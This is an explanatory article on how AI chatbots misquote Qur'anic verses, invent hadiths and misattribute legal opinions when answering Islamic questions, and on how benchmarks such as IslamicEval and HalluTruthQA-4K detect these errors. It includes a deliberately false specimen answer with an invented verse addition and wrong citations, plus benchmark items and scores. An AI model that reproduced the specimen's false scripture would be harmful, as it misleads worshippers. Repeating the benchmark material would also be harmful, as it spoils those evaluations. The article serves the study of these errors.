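# Invented scholarly opinions and misquoted scripture in AI answers to religious questions

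## What a religious answer claims, and which claims are factual

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek run on large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to continue a piece of writing. Many people now ask these chatbots about religion. A Muslim who wonders whether illness excuses a missed fast might once have asked the imam of the local mosque, but can now type the question into a phone and get an answer in seconds. Such an answer often quotes scripture, cites a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, reports what scholars have held and closes with advice.

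When answering religious questions, AI models sometimes alter verses, invent sayings that appear in no collection, or credit scholars with opinions they never gave. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning that a model presents a false or made-up statement as fact. In *Islamic Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Mouhoub (2026) says that a wrong date in a history answer may only inconvenience the reader, while an invented saying or a wrong verse number can mislead people about how to worship.

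Errors are harder to define in answers about religion than in dates. Scholars of the same religion disagree about many rulings, and a ruling is not false just because the reader follows a different authority from the one the answer relies on. Before counting errors, an evaluator has to decide which parts of an answer can be false in the ordinary sense.

### The basic terms

Most of the research on this problem concerns Islam and uses Islamic terms. A verse, called an *ayah* in the Qur'an, is a numbered unit of scripture. A hadith is a report of what the Prophet said, did or approved. It consists of the *isnad*, the chain of named people who handed the report down, and the *matn*, its wording. Hadith critics study both and give each report a grade, such as sound, good, weak or forged. Two ninth-century compilers, al-Bukhari and Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj, made the collections that Sunni Muslims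 trust most. Writers usually cite a hadith by the compiler's name and a number.

A school (*madhhab*) is a tradition of Islamic law with its own methods and authoritative books. The four Sunni schools are the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. A recorded disagreement is a difference between scholars or schools that the tradition's own books document.

A fatwa is a qualified scholar's (a mufti's) answer to a legal question. It guides people but is not legally binding, according to Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*. Writing for Jordan's official fatwa department in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, Al-Sharif (2026) describes issuing fatwas as clarifying God's rulings for the changing realities of people's lives.

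### Five kinds of claim

A single paragraph from a chatbot can contain claims that need different tests. It helps to separate claims about how a quotation is worded, where it appears, whether it is authentic, who holds a view, and what the questioner should do.

Anyone who attributes a quotation to the Qur'an claims that the Qur'an contains those words. The reference is a separate claim, because either the wording or the verse number can be wrong when the other is right. For a hadith, the reference normally includes the collection and the number, and often the first narrator. The wording and the reference are the claims a reader can usually look up.

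Claims about authenticity are harder to classify. If an answer calls a hadith sound, a reader can find out whether a particular critic graded it that way, but specialists have to judge whether the critic was right, and critics sometimes disagree.

An attribution claim assigns a statement or view to a named text, scholar or school. Readers can check many of these claims because the schools wrote their positions down. One fatwa from An-Najah National University, whose scholars in Nablus answer legal questions online, cites the schools' manuals by volume and page, so a reader can look up the Hanafi jurist Ibn Abidin, volume 1, page 555. Checking the manuals works well when an answer assigns a school the opposite of its written position, but poorly when an answer mentions a dissenter whom no manual names.

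Advice such as "You may do this" makes a ruling claim, a statement in the answer's own voice that something is permitted, required or forbidden. If the claim doesn't say whose ruling it is, a reader can often find a school for which it holds. Whether a particular person should act on it today is a judgement. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, said in remarks published in Sada El-Balad's *منصة «حصين» ليست بديلًا عن المفتي* that a mufti has to question the person who asks and weigh that person's psychological, social and economic situation before applying a rule. The classic example is a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection, in which two men asked the Prophet whether a fasting man may kiss his wife. He allowed it for one, who was old, and forbade it for the other, who was young. A checker with only the question and a list of correct answers would have to mark one of those replies wrong.

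### May prayers be combined because of rain?

Muslims pray five times a day, and each prayer has its own period. Combining two prayers means performing both within the period of one of them. The noon prayer can be combined with the afternoon prayer, and the sunset prayer with the night prayer. Travel is a familiar reason for combining prayers, but scholars disagree about whether rain is a valid reason.

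The texts support different conclusions. Verse 4:103 of the Qur'an makes prayer a duty "at fixed hours", in the translation that IslamOnline's *Combining prayers during rain* uses. But in a hadith, Ibn Abbas, a companion of the Prophet, reported that the Prophet joined both pairs of prayers when there was neither fear nor travel. IslamQA's *Combining two prayers because of rain*, a copy of a Jordanian ruling, credits the report to Muslim's collection. Another version, also credited to Muslim, has "rain" instead of "travel".

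The four schools reached three different positions from this material. According to An-Najah National University, Hanafi jurists do not accept rain as a reason to combine prayers. They let only pilgrims do so, at Arafat and Muzdalifa, two stations of the pilgrimage to Mecca. Maliki and Hanbali jurists accept rain as a reason to combine the sunset and night prayers, but no others. Shafi'i jurists accept it for both pairs of prayers.

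In IslamOnline's summary, Shafi'is allow combining two prayers only if it is raining at the start of both, and they pray both in the earlier prayer's time. Malikis allow it in the mosque for rain that has come or is expected, and also for mud on a dark road. Hanbalis allow it for snow, ice, severe cold and rain heavy enough to soak clothing, but only for someone who comes to the mosque from far enough away to suffer from the weather. This excludes anyone who lives next door or can walk there under cover.

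Islamweb's *Combining the Jumu‘ah and ‘Asr prayers due to rain* quotes the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudamah, who does not permit combining the noon and afternoon prayers in rain. It also quotes the Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi, who permits combining the Friday prayer, which replaces the noon prayer that day, with the afternoon prayer. A chatbot that reported either opinion under its author's name would be correct, though reporting both would be more useful. Neither answer would contain a hallucination, even though the two rulings contradict each other in substance.

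Knowing all this does not settle what a particular worshipper should do. IslamOnline accepts that rain can justify combining prayers, but advises readers who live close to the mosque or can easily drive there to keep the prayers at their separate times. In *Combining two Prayers because of Rain* (2010), from Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, worshippers at a Jordanian mosque ask the state's muftis what the conditions for combining are. They also ask whether those who think the conditions are unmet have a duty to say so when others in the congregation insist on combining, which is a harder question that no reference work has an entry for.

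### A faulty answer to the same question

Omar Amer, a student of Islamic law at the Franco-Arab University of Africa in Mali, put the rain question to a chatbot for his master's thesis. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, for 30 fatwas on topics from prayer, alms and divorce to cryptocurrency and organ donation, and compared the replies with reliable sources and the opinions of jurists. The fullest press account is an article in the Bangladeshi daily Prothom Alo, under a headline about how accurate a fatwa from AI can be.

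Asked about rain, one of the models answered that combining prayers is valid only in travel and in *hadana*, a family law term for the custody and upbringing of children that has no bearing on prayer. The answer would be wrong even without that word. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools all accept rain as a reason to combine at least one pair of prayers, and Hanafi jurists do not let ordinary travellers combine. So none of the four schools teaches the rule that the answer states as plain law, and a reader can establish this without taking a side in the dispute over rain.

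Other replies mix the kinds of claim within a single sentence. Asked about the *qunut*, a supplication that some Muslims recite in the dawn prayer, a model called it an illegitimate innovation and added that it makes the prayer invalid. The first claim is a partisan ruling with some support in the tradition. In a hadith that al-Tirmidhi collected, a man who had prayed behind the Prophet and the early caliphs calls the practice something new. Hanafis and Hanbalis do not prescribe it at dawn, while Malikis and Shafi'is recommend it. The second claim is a false statement of law, since according to Prothom Alo no school holds that the qunut invalidates the prayer.

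Some of the faults were omissions or unhelpful advice rather than false statements. Asked about paying alms through an app, Bard left out the intention to give alms, without which the payment does not count as worship. A diabetic who asked about fasting was told that it is allowed if health permits, which is true but not very helpful, because a mufti who knew the patient might forbid the fast. On one question, ChatGPT correctly stated the principle that interest remains forbidden whether a person or a machine sets the rate.

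A second article in Prothom Alo, citing an Al Jazeera report of 8 September 2026, describes most of the answers as incomplete or wrong. This combines two different failings, and the figure is based on 30 questions put to chatbots that their makers have since replaced. Amer's examples are good evidence of the forms that errors take, but they don't reliably show how often today's systems make them. Researchers have begun testing newer models in a similar way. At the University of Kirkuk in Iraq, عبد الله (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وأثره في الفهم الخاطئ للأحكام الشرعية*, put difficult legal questions to Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini, paying particular attention to how they attribute opinions and keep the schools apart.

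### A specimen answer, taken apart

The answer below is invented for illustration. It contains deliberate errors, including a false verse, and nobody should rely on it.

> **Made-up specimen.** Yes, you may combine prayers when it rains. The Qur'an says (4:103): "Prayer is enjoined on the believers at fixed hours, except in hardship." In a sound hadith, Ibn Abbas reports that the Prophet combined the noon and afternoon prayers, and the sunset and night prayers, without fear or travel (Sahih al-Bukhari, 705). The Hanafi school therefore allows residents to combine both pairs in rain, although some early jurists of Damascus required them to repeat the second prayer at home. You should join the combined prayer at your mosque this evening.

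| Claim in the specimen | Kind of claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse 4:103 contains "except in hardship" | Wording | The Arabic text of the Qur'an | False; the verse number is right and the exception is an addition |
| The hadith is number 705 in al-Bukhari's collection | Location | The collections themselves | False; 705 is its number in Muslim's collection |
| The hadith is sound | Authenticity | The verdicts of hadith critics | Supported; Muslim set out to collect only reports he judged sound |
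| The Hanafi school allows both pairs in rain | Who holds a view | Hanafi law books | False; this is the Shafi'i position |
| Jurists of Damascus required a repeated prayer | Who holds a view | The specimen names no book or jurist | Invented, though a failed search could not prove it |
| Combining is allowed, and you should do it tonight | What to do | No text settles it | A ruling and a judgement, with no mention of the disagreement |

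Three of the four schools would agree with the opening "yes" for the sunset and night prayers. Many jurists reach this conclusion legitimately, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would accept the answer despite its false verse. Comparing English translations would not be enough either, because translators word the same verse differently. "Fixed hours" and "appointed times" may translate the same Arabic, but no Arabic in the verse corresponds to the added exception.

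The sentence about the Hanafis would have been a true attribution claim if it had said "some Hanafis allow it." The school as a whole does not allow it, but another fatwa from An-Najah National University notes that some Hanafi scholars side with the Shafi'is on this question.

The dissent from Damascus is the hardest claim to check because it is vague. Real AI answers can have the same problem. When Khadmi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Mufti*, asked ChatGPT whether a Muslim woman may marry a non-Muslim man, the reply began by saying that "some jurists" allow it if he is a Jew or a Christian. A reader can expose a false reference to al-Bukhari by checking the book, but cannot look up "some jurists".

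### Why a model can produce a citation with nothing behind it

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. In its basic training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of an existing document, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next piece more probable. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true.

Religious writing is full of fixed forms. A hadith citation gives the narrator, the words of the Prophet, the name of a collection and a number, in that order, and a model sees this sequence so often that it learns it very well. It sees the number of any particular report much less often, and may learn it weakly or not at all. When a user asks for evidence, the model still follows the form and fills in a probable number and a probable collection, such as al-Bukhari's, which could plausibly follow almost any hadith.

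The same mechanism can produce a dissent that no scholar expressed. Law books often report a majority view and then the jurists who disagreed with it. A model that has just stated the majority view is therefore likely to add "although some jurists held otherwise", whether or not any did. The stray *hadana* in Amer's example may have a similar origin. Arabic jurists habitually pair *safar* (travel) with *hadar* (being at home), and *hadar* and *hadana* begin with the same two Arabic consonants. This is a guess, and a reporting error could explain the word equally well.

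Developers can reduce the problem by having the system search a library of sources and write its answer from what it finds. Mouhoub considers such a search a basic requirement for Islamic question answering, but also cites general tests in which models made errors even when given the retrieved evidence. A model that writes fluent, elegant Arabic can still confuse the schools.

### Four views of what should count as an error

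People who evaluate these systems and religious bodies that comment on them disagree about which claims should count against an answer. One view is that a checker should judge only the quotations, marking a verse or hadith wrong when it departs from a fixed text. A second is that the checker should compare the whole answer, including any advice, with one that qualified people have verified. A third treats a ruling as a report of what a named school holds. *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, by Alharbi, Almarwani and Aloufi, takes this approach to Maliki law because each school reasons by its own rules. A fourth counts an attribution as faulty if nobody can trace it. This requirement has roots in the *isnad*, which About Islam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025) describes as foundational to authentic Islamic knowledge.

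## First view: judge only the quotations, against a fixed text

The main argument for judging an AI answer by its quotations alone is that a checker needs a copy of the text and a rule for comparing the quotation with it, but not a position on any point of law. Jurists who disagree about combining prayers in rain still read the same verse 4:103. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i would both reject the words "except in hardship" in the specimen answer because the verse does not contain them, and neither would have to change their view on combining prayers.

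False quotations can also be hard to spot. *TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for catching them, reproduces an answer that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave to a question about the virtue of prayer. The answer opens with genuine words from verse 29:45, then gives a supposed verse that calls prayer the key to Paradise, citing it as verse 72 of the chapter *al-Nur*. No such verse exists, and *al-Nur* has only 64 verses. Few Muslims would find the sentiment strange, so a reader would probably have to know the text well or look it up to notice anything wrong.

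A program can do part of this lookup. *Muslim* (2026), a paper about an Arabic voice assistant of that name, describes a verse checker that uses no language model. The checker converts a passage to a standard spelling and searches the Qur'an for it. It gave the right result in 122 of the 124 test cases released with it. Both failures occurred because a single wrong word turned one verse into an exact match for another, so the checker found no error. Short quotations can also be ambiguous. About one verse in six opens with the same four words as another, and nobody can tell from those words alone which verse the speaker meant.

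### How IslamicEval collected and marked its answers

IslamicEval applies this approach to the answers of language models. It is a shared task, a contest in which the organisers publish data and a scoring rule. Research teams build systems and run them on test material whose correct labels they have not seen. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) describe the first edition, which they organised for a conference on Arabic language processing.

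The researchers took 251 Arabic questions from an earlier contest about the Qur'an, on topics including law and the interpretation of scripture. They put each question to six language models and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. That instruction probably affected the results, because a model that has to produce evidence will quote more scripture than it might in ordinary conversation, and so has more chances to invent some.

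Three Egyptian linguists with expertise in Islamic studies highlighted every passage that an answer presented as a verse or a hadith and labelled it correct or incorrect. When a passage was incorrect, they worked out which text the model seemed to be quoting and copied in the correct version. If they could not find one, they wrote "Wrong".

IslamicEval (2025) gave the teams the standard texts as data files and required them to use those files. The standard was the Qur'an in Uthmani script, its traditional spelling, for verses and the six collections that Sunni Muslims treat as the most authoritative, including al-Bukhari's and Muslim's, for hadiths.

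Under the marking rules, a single mistake makes the whole quotation incorrect, however long it is. An incomplete verse or hadith counts as a mistake, and so does a wrong diacritic, one of the small marks that show short vowels in Arabic. These marks can change the meaning. In verse 9:3, God and his Messenger disown the idolaters, but changing one vowel would make God disown the Messenger too. A model can omit some or all of the marks without penalty.

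References do not count. An answer would lose nothing for quoting verse 4:103 perfectly but numbering it 3:104, or for crediting a hadith to the wrong collection. The annotators also ignored whether a quotation was relevant to the question.

The organisers' worked example shows how strict the marking is. The question asks for evidence that prophets do not know the unseen. One of the quoted hadiths says that the keys of the unseen are five and that none knows them but God. The annotators marked it incorrect because the Arabic pronoun for "them" has a different ending from the one in the reference text. The two versions would be identical in English translation, and a rule this strict may reject wordings found in other genuine versions of a hadith. The same answer also presents a garbled sentence about Solomon as a verse, and the annotators found no original for it.

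The annotators seem to have applied the rule about incomplete quotations more loosely in practice. In the same example, they accepted a quotation saying that nobody in the heavens or on earth knows the unseen except God, which is only the first part of verse 27:65. The verse goes on to say that people do not know when they will be raised from the dead. Jurists routinely quote fragments like this, and a checker that rejected them all would reject much of Islamic legal writing.

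### How often the six models misquoted

All six models are small by current standards, with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ALLaM and Jais were built mainly for Arabic. The Gemma-based models are versions of a Google model that the team behind Fanar, a Qatari AI system, adapted for its own use. One of them also used retrieval, which means it searched a library of texts before answering.

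| Model | Verses quoted | Verses correct | Hadiths quoted | Hadiths correct | False quotations per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, adapted | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% | 1.7 |
| The same, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.01% | 467 | 63.17% | 1.9 |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% | 1.6 |
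| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% | 5.3 |

The first five columns come from Mubarak and colleagues, and the last follows from them by arithmetic.

Llama's percentages mean it quoted 564 hadiths and got three right. Size doesn't explain the difference between Llama and ALLaM, because ALLaM is slightly smaller. Training on Arabic probably explains more of it, although Jais, the largest of the six, also focuses on Arabic and still got most of its verses wrong.

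Every model quoted verses more accurately than hadiths. The organisers say this is because the Qur'an is short and its wording is standardised, whereas the hadith collections are far larger and more varied.

Retrieval raised the share of correct verses from 65.33% to 82.01%, and of correct hadiths from 38.17% to 63.17%. But answers with retrieval were also longer, averaging 742 words instead of 153, and quoted about three times as many verses. The number of false verses therefore rose from 190 to 294, while the number of false hadiths fell from 230 to 172. Overall, a typical answer with retrieval contained slightly more false quotations than one without it, and many more correct ones.

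Jais was wrong about most of what it quoted, but it wrote only 46 words per answer and so produced the fewest false quotations of the six models. Although the percentage of correct quotations is a good measure of how far to trust any one quotation, it is a poor measure of how much false scripture a model produces.

### What newer models can do

Larger and more recent models do much better on questions about the texts. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions between December 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 scored 98.9% on identifying verses, compared with 35.5% for the older GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 87.6% on naming the source of a hadith, and GPT-4 scored 55.2%. GPT-5 also chose the right words to fill a gap in a hadith 95.2% of the time.

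Given these figures, a current leading model would probably misquote less often than Llama did. The figures don't give its actual rate, because picking the right verse from a list is easier than writing one out word for word from memory. A model could recognise a hadith in a multiple-choice test and still change a phrase when quoting it.

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examined chatbots' full answers and found missing or vague citations considerably more often than outright fabrication. Typical faults were hadiths with no book or number and sentences that began "scholars have said" but named no one. If current systems usually fail this way, a test of wording alone will miss a growing share of their faults. An accurate hadith introduced only by "the Prophet said" would get full marks under the 2025 rules.

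### Finding and validating quotations

The teams had to automate what the linguists had done by hand. The organisers divided the work into three subtasks: find the quotations in an answer, decide whether each is correct, and supply the right text for those that are not. Five teams took part, but only three entered more than the first subtask. The three were TCE, a group mainly from Tanta University in Egypt; HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company; and BurhanAI. *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) describes HUMAIN's system, and *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task* (Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues, 2025) describes BurhanAI's.

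Each subtask had a baseline, the score of a trivial system that gives the same response every time.

| Subtask | What the baseline does | Baseline | BurhanAI | HUMAIN | TCE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding quotations (F1) | Finds none | 36.17% | 90.06% | 87.20% | 86.11% |
| Validating them (accuracy) | Calls all of them correct | 70.00% | 88.60% | 86.14% | 89.82% |
| Correcting errors (accuracy) | Calls all of them uncorrectable | 67.52% | 66.56% | 68.18% | Did not enter |

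The score for finding quotations is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the marked text that is quotation, and recall is the share of the quotations that the system marked. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a system with a precision of 90% and a recall of 60% gets 72%. The organisers calculated F1 character by character for verses, hadiths and everything else, and averaged the three. Without this averaging, a system could score well by marking nothing, because most of an answer is ordinary prose.

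Finding quotations was the easiest part for language models, because cues such as "God Almighty said" often precede a quotation. BurhanAI's best entry used a fairly small OpenAI model, o4-mini, which could run short programs to count characters. A system trained on examples made from rules and templates reached only 66.97%. The organisers concluded that lists of patterns cannot cover all the ways a model introduces and distorts a quotation.

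The validation subtask is closest to the argument for this view, because it tests only whether a quotation matches the book. The published percentages fit a test set of 570 quotations, of which 171 were false. The baseline missed all 171 false quotations and still scored 70%. TCE's system, the best of the three, made about 58 mistakes.

For each quotation, the system searched the reference texts for the most similar passages. It then gave GPT-4o the quotation with one passage at a time and asked whether the two matched. Once GPT-4o found a match, the system accepted the quotation and checked no more passages. ElKoumy and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to require identical words for verses but to allow small differences in hadiths, which have come down in more than one wording.

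For HUMAIN, Omayrah and colleagues instead used a program to compare the letters and words directly. They accepted a verse that was at least 90% similar to the reference, to allow for differences in spelling, but required a hadith to appear in the reference text exactly. The two systems scored about the same on verses (91.21% for TCE and 90.20% for HUMAIN), but TCE scored much higher on hadiths (86.63% against 76.74%). This suggests that some tolerance helps with hadiths, although the teams' methods differed in too many other ways to be sure.

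HUMAIN's tolerance for verses can let through the kind of error that the marking rules are meant to catch, because a long verse with one changed word can still have a similarity above 90%. Both teams also accepted fragments of a verse or hadith as correct, and their high scores are further evidence that the annotators often did the same.

The overall accuracy doesn't show that most of GPT-4o's mistakes were false quotations it accepted as true. On 247 practice quotations, it wrongly rejected only two of the 147 true ones but accepted 22 of the 100 false ones, 19 of which were verses. Smaller models did much worse, and one with 4 billion parameters accepted 77 of the 100. The design may contribute to this, because comparing a quotation with one candidate after another gives the model many chances to accept it by mistake. Accepting false quotations is the worse error for a tool meant to stop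 false scripture, because readers have less reason to look up a verse that a checker has approved.

### Why correction barely beats giving up

In the third subtask, the system receives quotations known to be false and has to give the correct text for each, or indicate that none exists. After removing a few optional marks, the organisers counted a correction as right only if it matched their own exactly.

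A system that always answers "no correction exists" scores 67.52%, because the experts could identify no original for about two-thirds of the false quotations. These were either invented or too garbled to trace. The proportion depends on which models produced the errors. Llama accounts for about 40% of all the false quotations in the full data, and a better model might make more small errors and fewer inventions.

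HUMAIN's winning score of 68.18% is less than one percentage point higher than the baseline's. The published scores fit a test set of 308 false quotations, of which HUMAIN got 210 right, the baseline 208 and BurhanAI's main entry 205. The difference of two between HUMAIN and the baseline could easily be chance.

HUMAIN's system may still have been useful, because it earned some of its marks by restoring real texts. The baseline restores none and earns all its marks on the 208 inventions. But HUMAIN's system lost nearly as many marks as it gained this way by offering real texts in place of inventions. If it restored 50 of the 100 quotations that had an original, for example, it must have reached 210 by leaving 160 of the inventions alone and "correcting" the other 48 into verses or hadiths that the annotators did not accept. Many such combinations give the same total, so we can't tell from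 the total how good the system is at repair.

Earlier versions of HUMAIN's system provide similar evidence. The system compares a false quotation with the reference texts and offers the closest match only if the similarity is above a threshold. With low thresholds, it scored 57.48%. A version with a higher threshold for verses and an added search for exact matches scored 65.91%. The final version, which also had a model that compares meanings and a higher threshold for hadiths, scored 68.18%. Better matching may explain some of the improvement, but some probably came from giving up more often, which is all the baseline does.

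A much more powerful model did not solve the problem. Al Adel and colleagues gave GPT-5 the reference texts as files, let it search them without limit, and set it to reason at length. It scored 61.04%, or about 188 of the 308. A model with good search tools can nearly always find some verse on the same theme, and may too readily treat it as the intended one. Omayrah and colleagues describe the same difficulty with invented quotations that share only one or two common words with any real text, and suggest that it may be better to offer no correction in such cases.

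The organisers say that models did consistently better on verses than on hadiths. This holds for finding and validating quotations but not for correcting them, where HUMAIN scored 62.21% on verses and 75.74% on hadiths. Perhaps more of the false hadiths were invented outright, and a cautious system gets those right by offering no correction.

Anyone running a chatbot will need to delete most false quotations rather than correct them, because there is nothing to restore. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, adds an option to the contest's correction task, letting a system hold back when it is unsure. Mubarak and colleagues would rather prevent the errors by having the model take its quotations from authentic sources as it writes. That is sensible, but retrieval is not enough by itself. In their own results, the Gemma-based model with retrieval still got 18% of its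 verses and 37% of its hadiths wrong.

### What the organisers left out

The organisers acknowledge several limits in the 2025 data. Only one annotator marked each answer, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have agreed, although the team reviewed the practice and test labels several times. The test set has 312 answers, all in Arabic, while hundreds of millions of Muslims discuss hadiths in languages such as Turkish, Malay and Urdu, which have their own language models. The data also covers only six models, too few to represent the rest.

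The annotators also did not assess whether the answers were accurate, complete or relevant to the question. This was a deliberate choice for the first edition. The guidelines leave completeness and relevance to future releases, and the organisers say a fuller evaluation should cover more than the text of the quotations.

### The 2026 edition

The second edition, IslamicEval (2026), covers some of what the first left out. It divides each citation into as many as four fragments: the verse, the matn of a hadith, its isnad, and the claimed source, such as a chapter and verse number or the name of a collection. A system must find and judge each fragment separately.

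In this scheme, a system judges an isnad or a claimed source only if the verse or matn is correct. If the wording is wrong, the other fragments get the label "not applicable" and don't count towards the score. This makes sense because an invented hadith has no true source to compare with the claimed one. But an invented saying credited to al-Bukhari then counts as one error, the same as one credited to nobody, even though al-Bukhari's name makes people much more likely to believe it.

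The table shows how both editions' rules would apply to the specimen answer about rain if that answer were in Arabic and quoted the hadith word for word.

| Part of the specimen | 2025 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Except in hardship", added to the verse | Error | Error |
| The verse number, 4:103 | Not checked | Not applicable, because the wording is false |
| The wording of the hadith | Correct | Correct |
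| "Sahih al-Bukhari, 705" | Not checked | Error |
| The ruling credited to the Hanafi school | Not checked | Not checked |
| The dissent in Damascus | Not checked | Not checked |
| The advice to combine prayers tonight | Not checked | Not checked |

*Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) lists four subtasks. Three are detection, judging and correction, much as before. The fourth is to check whether a citation is relevant to the question. This is a significant change, because a model can quote a verse perfectly in support of an unrelated claim, and comparing texts will never reveal that.

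Relevance is also more open to dispute. The 2025 edition included a separate contest to find passages of the Qur'an and al-Bukhari's collection that answer a question. Three specialists rated each passage on a four-point scale from a direct answer to irrelevant. Their agreement was only fair, scoring 0.283 for Qur'anic passages and 0.235 for hadiths on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The new subtask asks a simpler question, so experts may agree more often, but it gives up some of the neutrality that makes checking quotations attractive.

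Systems in the 2026 edition can have at most 13 billion parameters, which seems to exclude GPT-4o, the model TCE relied on for validation. In TCE's tests, a 12-billion-parameter model accepted 63 of the 100 false quotations. Lower scores in 2026 would therefore not show that the problem had become harder, and higher scores would be good news for mosques and small developers that can't pay for a large model.

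Teams submitted their results on 1 August 2026, but no scores or overview paper had appeared by early October. The organisers will hold the contest's session at the ArabicNLP conference in Budapest. ImageEval's *Call for Participation* (2026), for another contest at the same event, lists the conference dates as 24–29 October.

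## Second view: judge the whole answer against a verified answer

A chatbot can quote a verse accurately but name the wrong prophet as the speaker. It can also credit a sound hadith to the wrong narrator, or put a real battle in the wrong year. A checker that only compares quotations with their sources will miss all of these errors, which is the main argument for judging the whole answer. Evaluators who do this start with an answer that a qualified person has verified, then look for anything in the model's answer that conflicts with it or that the evidence does not support.

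The mistakes can be very basic. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTruthQA-4K*, asked a model which prophet built ships and which verses of the Qur'an mention it. The model said Moses, but the correct answer is Noah, in verses 37 and 38 of the chapter *Hud*. They also asked which companion the Prophet was praying for when he said "O God, give him understanding of the religion". The model named Mu'adh ibn Jabal instead of Ibn Abbas, an error that comparing the quoted words would not reveal.

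### Building HalluTruthQA-4K

HalluTruthQA-4K contains 4,000 Arabic questions, each with a model's answer and a verified one. It extends *HalluTruthQA* (2026), which had 2,400. A quarter of the questions are about Islam, and the others cover history, science and geography.

Experts in each field wrote the questions and checked the correct answers against reliable sources. For Islam, the sources included the fatwa websites Islamweb and IslamQA, and reference books on the Qur'an, creed and the life of the Prophet. The researchers then put every question to Fanar-1-9B, a small model from the Fanar project. They used only one model so that differences in style between models would not affect the data.

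One expert per field read each answer in full and labelled it a hallucination if it contained any claim that was incorrect, fabricated, unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with the context. For each error, the expert marked the words at fault and explained what was wrong. The experts also wrote one correct answer to each question and five distractors, which are wrong answers meant to look plausible. Two trained research assistants reviewed all of this work and sent disputed cases back to the expert for a final decision.

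### Marking the smallest complete error

The experts had to mark the shortest stretch of text that identified the mistake. For example, the researchers asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places where the reader should prostrate. Fanar correctly named *al-Hajj* but gave the verses as 18 and 29, when the second should be 77. The expert marked only the number 29. IslamicEval's annotators, by contrast, highlighted whole quotations.

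Bekhouche and colleagues also set out how to treat answers that are hard to classify:

| Case | Decision |
|---|---|
| The main answer is right but the supporting evidence is wrong | Hallucination; mark only the false evidence |
| The answer uses different words for the same meaning | Not a hallucination |
| The answer gives the date in the other calendar, Islamic or Western | Not a hallucination if both dates refer to the same event |
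| The answer contains two independent errors | Mark and explain each one separately |
| The whole answer is unusable, nonsensical or irrelevant | Hallucination; mark all of it |

The first rule matters most for religious answers. A chatbot might correctly say that a practice is allowed but support this with an invented saying of the Prophet. Someone who acts on the answer will do nothing wrong, but may teach the invented saying to others.

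The rule is also blunt, because it gives an answer with one wrong verse number the same label as a page of invention. The marked passages show how much of an answer is wrong, but they are much harder for a machine to reproduce than the label. In the tests reported with *HalluTruthQA*, the best of four open models scored 0.880 out of 1 for detecting faulty answers, while the best score for locating the faulty words was 0.516. Other evaluators avoid the problem by scoring each claim separately.

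In the specimen answer about rain, these rules would catch the words added to the verse, the wrong hadith collection and the position credited to the Hanafis. They would also catch the dissent in Damascus, because an unsupported claim counts as an error even if nobody can prove it false. The opening "yes" is harder to judge, because it would pass only if it matched the ruling the expert had written down as correct.

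### Errors in half of the answers about Islam

Of Fanar's 1,000 answers about Islam, 497 (49.7%) contained at least one error. This was the highest rate of the four subjects, slightly above geography and science. History had the lowest, at 35.3%. The expert marked 686 errors in the answers about Islam, or about 1.4 per faulty answer.

The errors about Islam also differed in kind. In science, 92.6% of the errors were wrong facts, such as an incorrect number or definition, while in Islamic knowledge, 60.9% were what Bekhouche and colleagues classify as wrong or missing evidence: claims with no support, verses or hadiths cited for something they do not show, statements credited to the wrong source, and details more specific than the evidence allows. This supports reading the whole answer, because many of these faults can occur in an answer with a correct conclusion and an accurate quotation.

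An answer that named the right chapter but the wrong verse counts in full towards Fanar's 49.7%, so the figure does not mean that half of its answers reached the wrong conclusion. Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. Across all four subjects, the experts found errors in 20.2% of answers of up to five words and 59.3% of those with 16 to 30 words. A model could therefore improve its score by explaining less, which would not help a worshipper who wanted to know the reason for a ruling.

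All of these answers came from one model with 9 billion parameters, a limitation that Bekhouche and colleagues acknowledge, so the rate may not hold for leading chatbots.

### Questions with only one good answer

An evaluator needs a verified answer to compare against. Bekhouche and colleagues revised or removed any question that was ambiguous or had several defensible answers. They allowed an answer to vary only in wording. The research assistants also checked that each set of six options contained exactly one defensible answer.

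This made the labels more consistent. The experts and the research assistants reached a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement, on whether an answer contained a hallucination, and they agreed on the correct option for 97.6% of the questions. The specialists who rated passages for IslamicEval's search contest stayed below 0.3 on a similar scale. They had to judge how well a passage answered a question, which is much harder to agree on than whether verse 29 should be verse 77.

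The high agreement has other causes too. The research assistants reviewed labels that an expert had already written, and people tend to agree more this way than when they label from scratch. Only one expert was responsible for the Islamic questions, and that expert also settled the disputed cases. The figures show that trained reviewers found this expert's decisions reasonable, but not that a Hanafi and a Maliki scholar would have made the same decisions.

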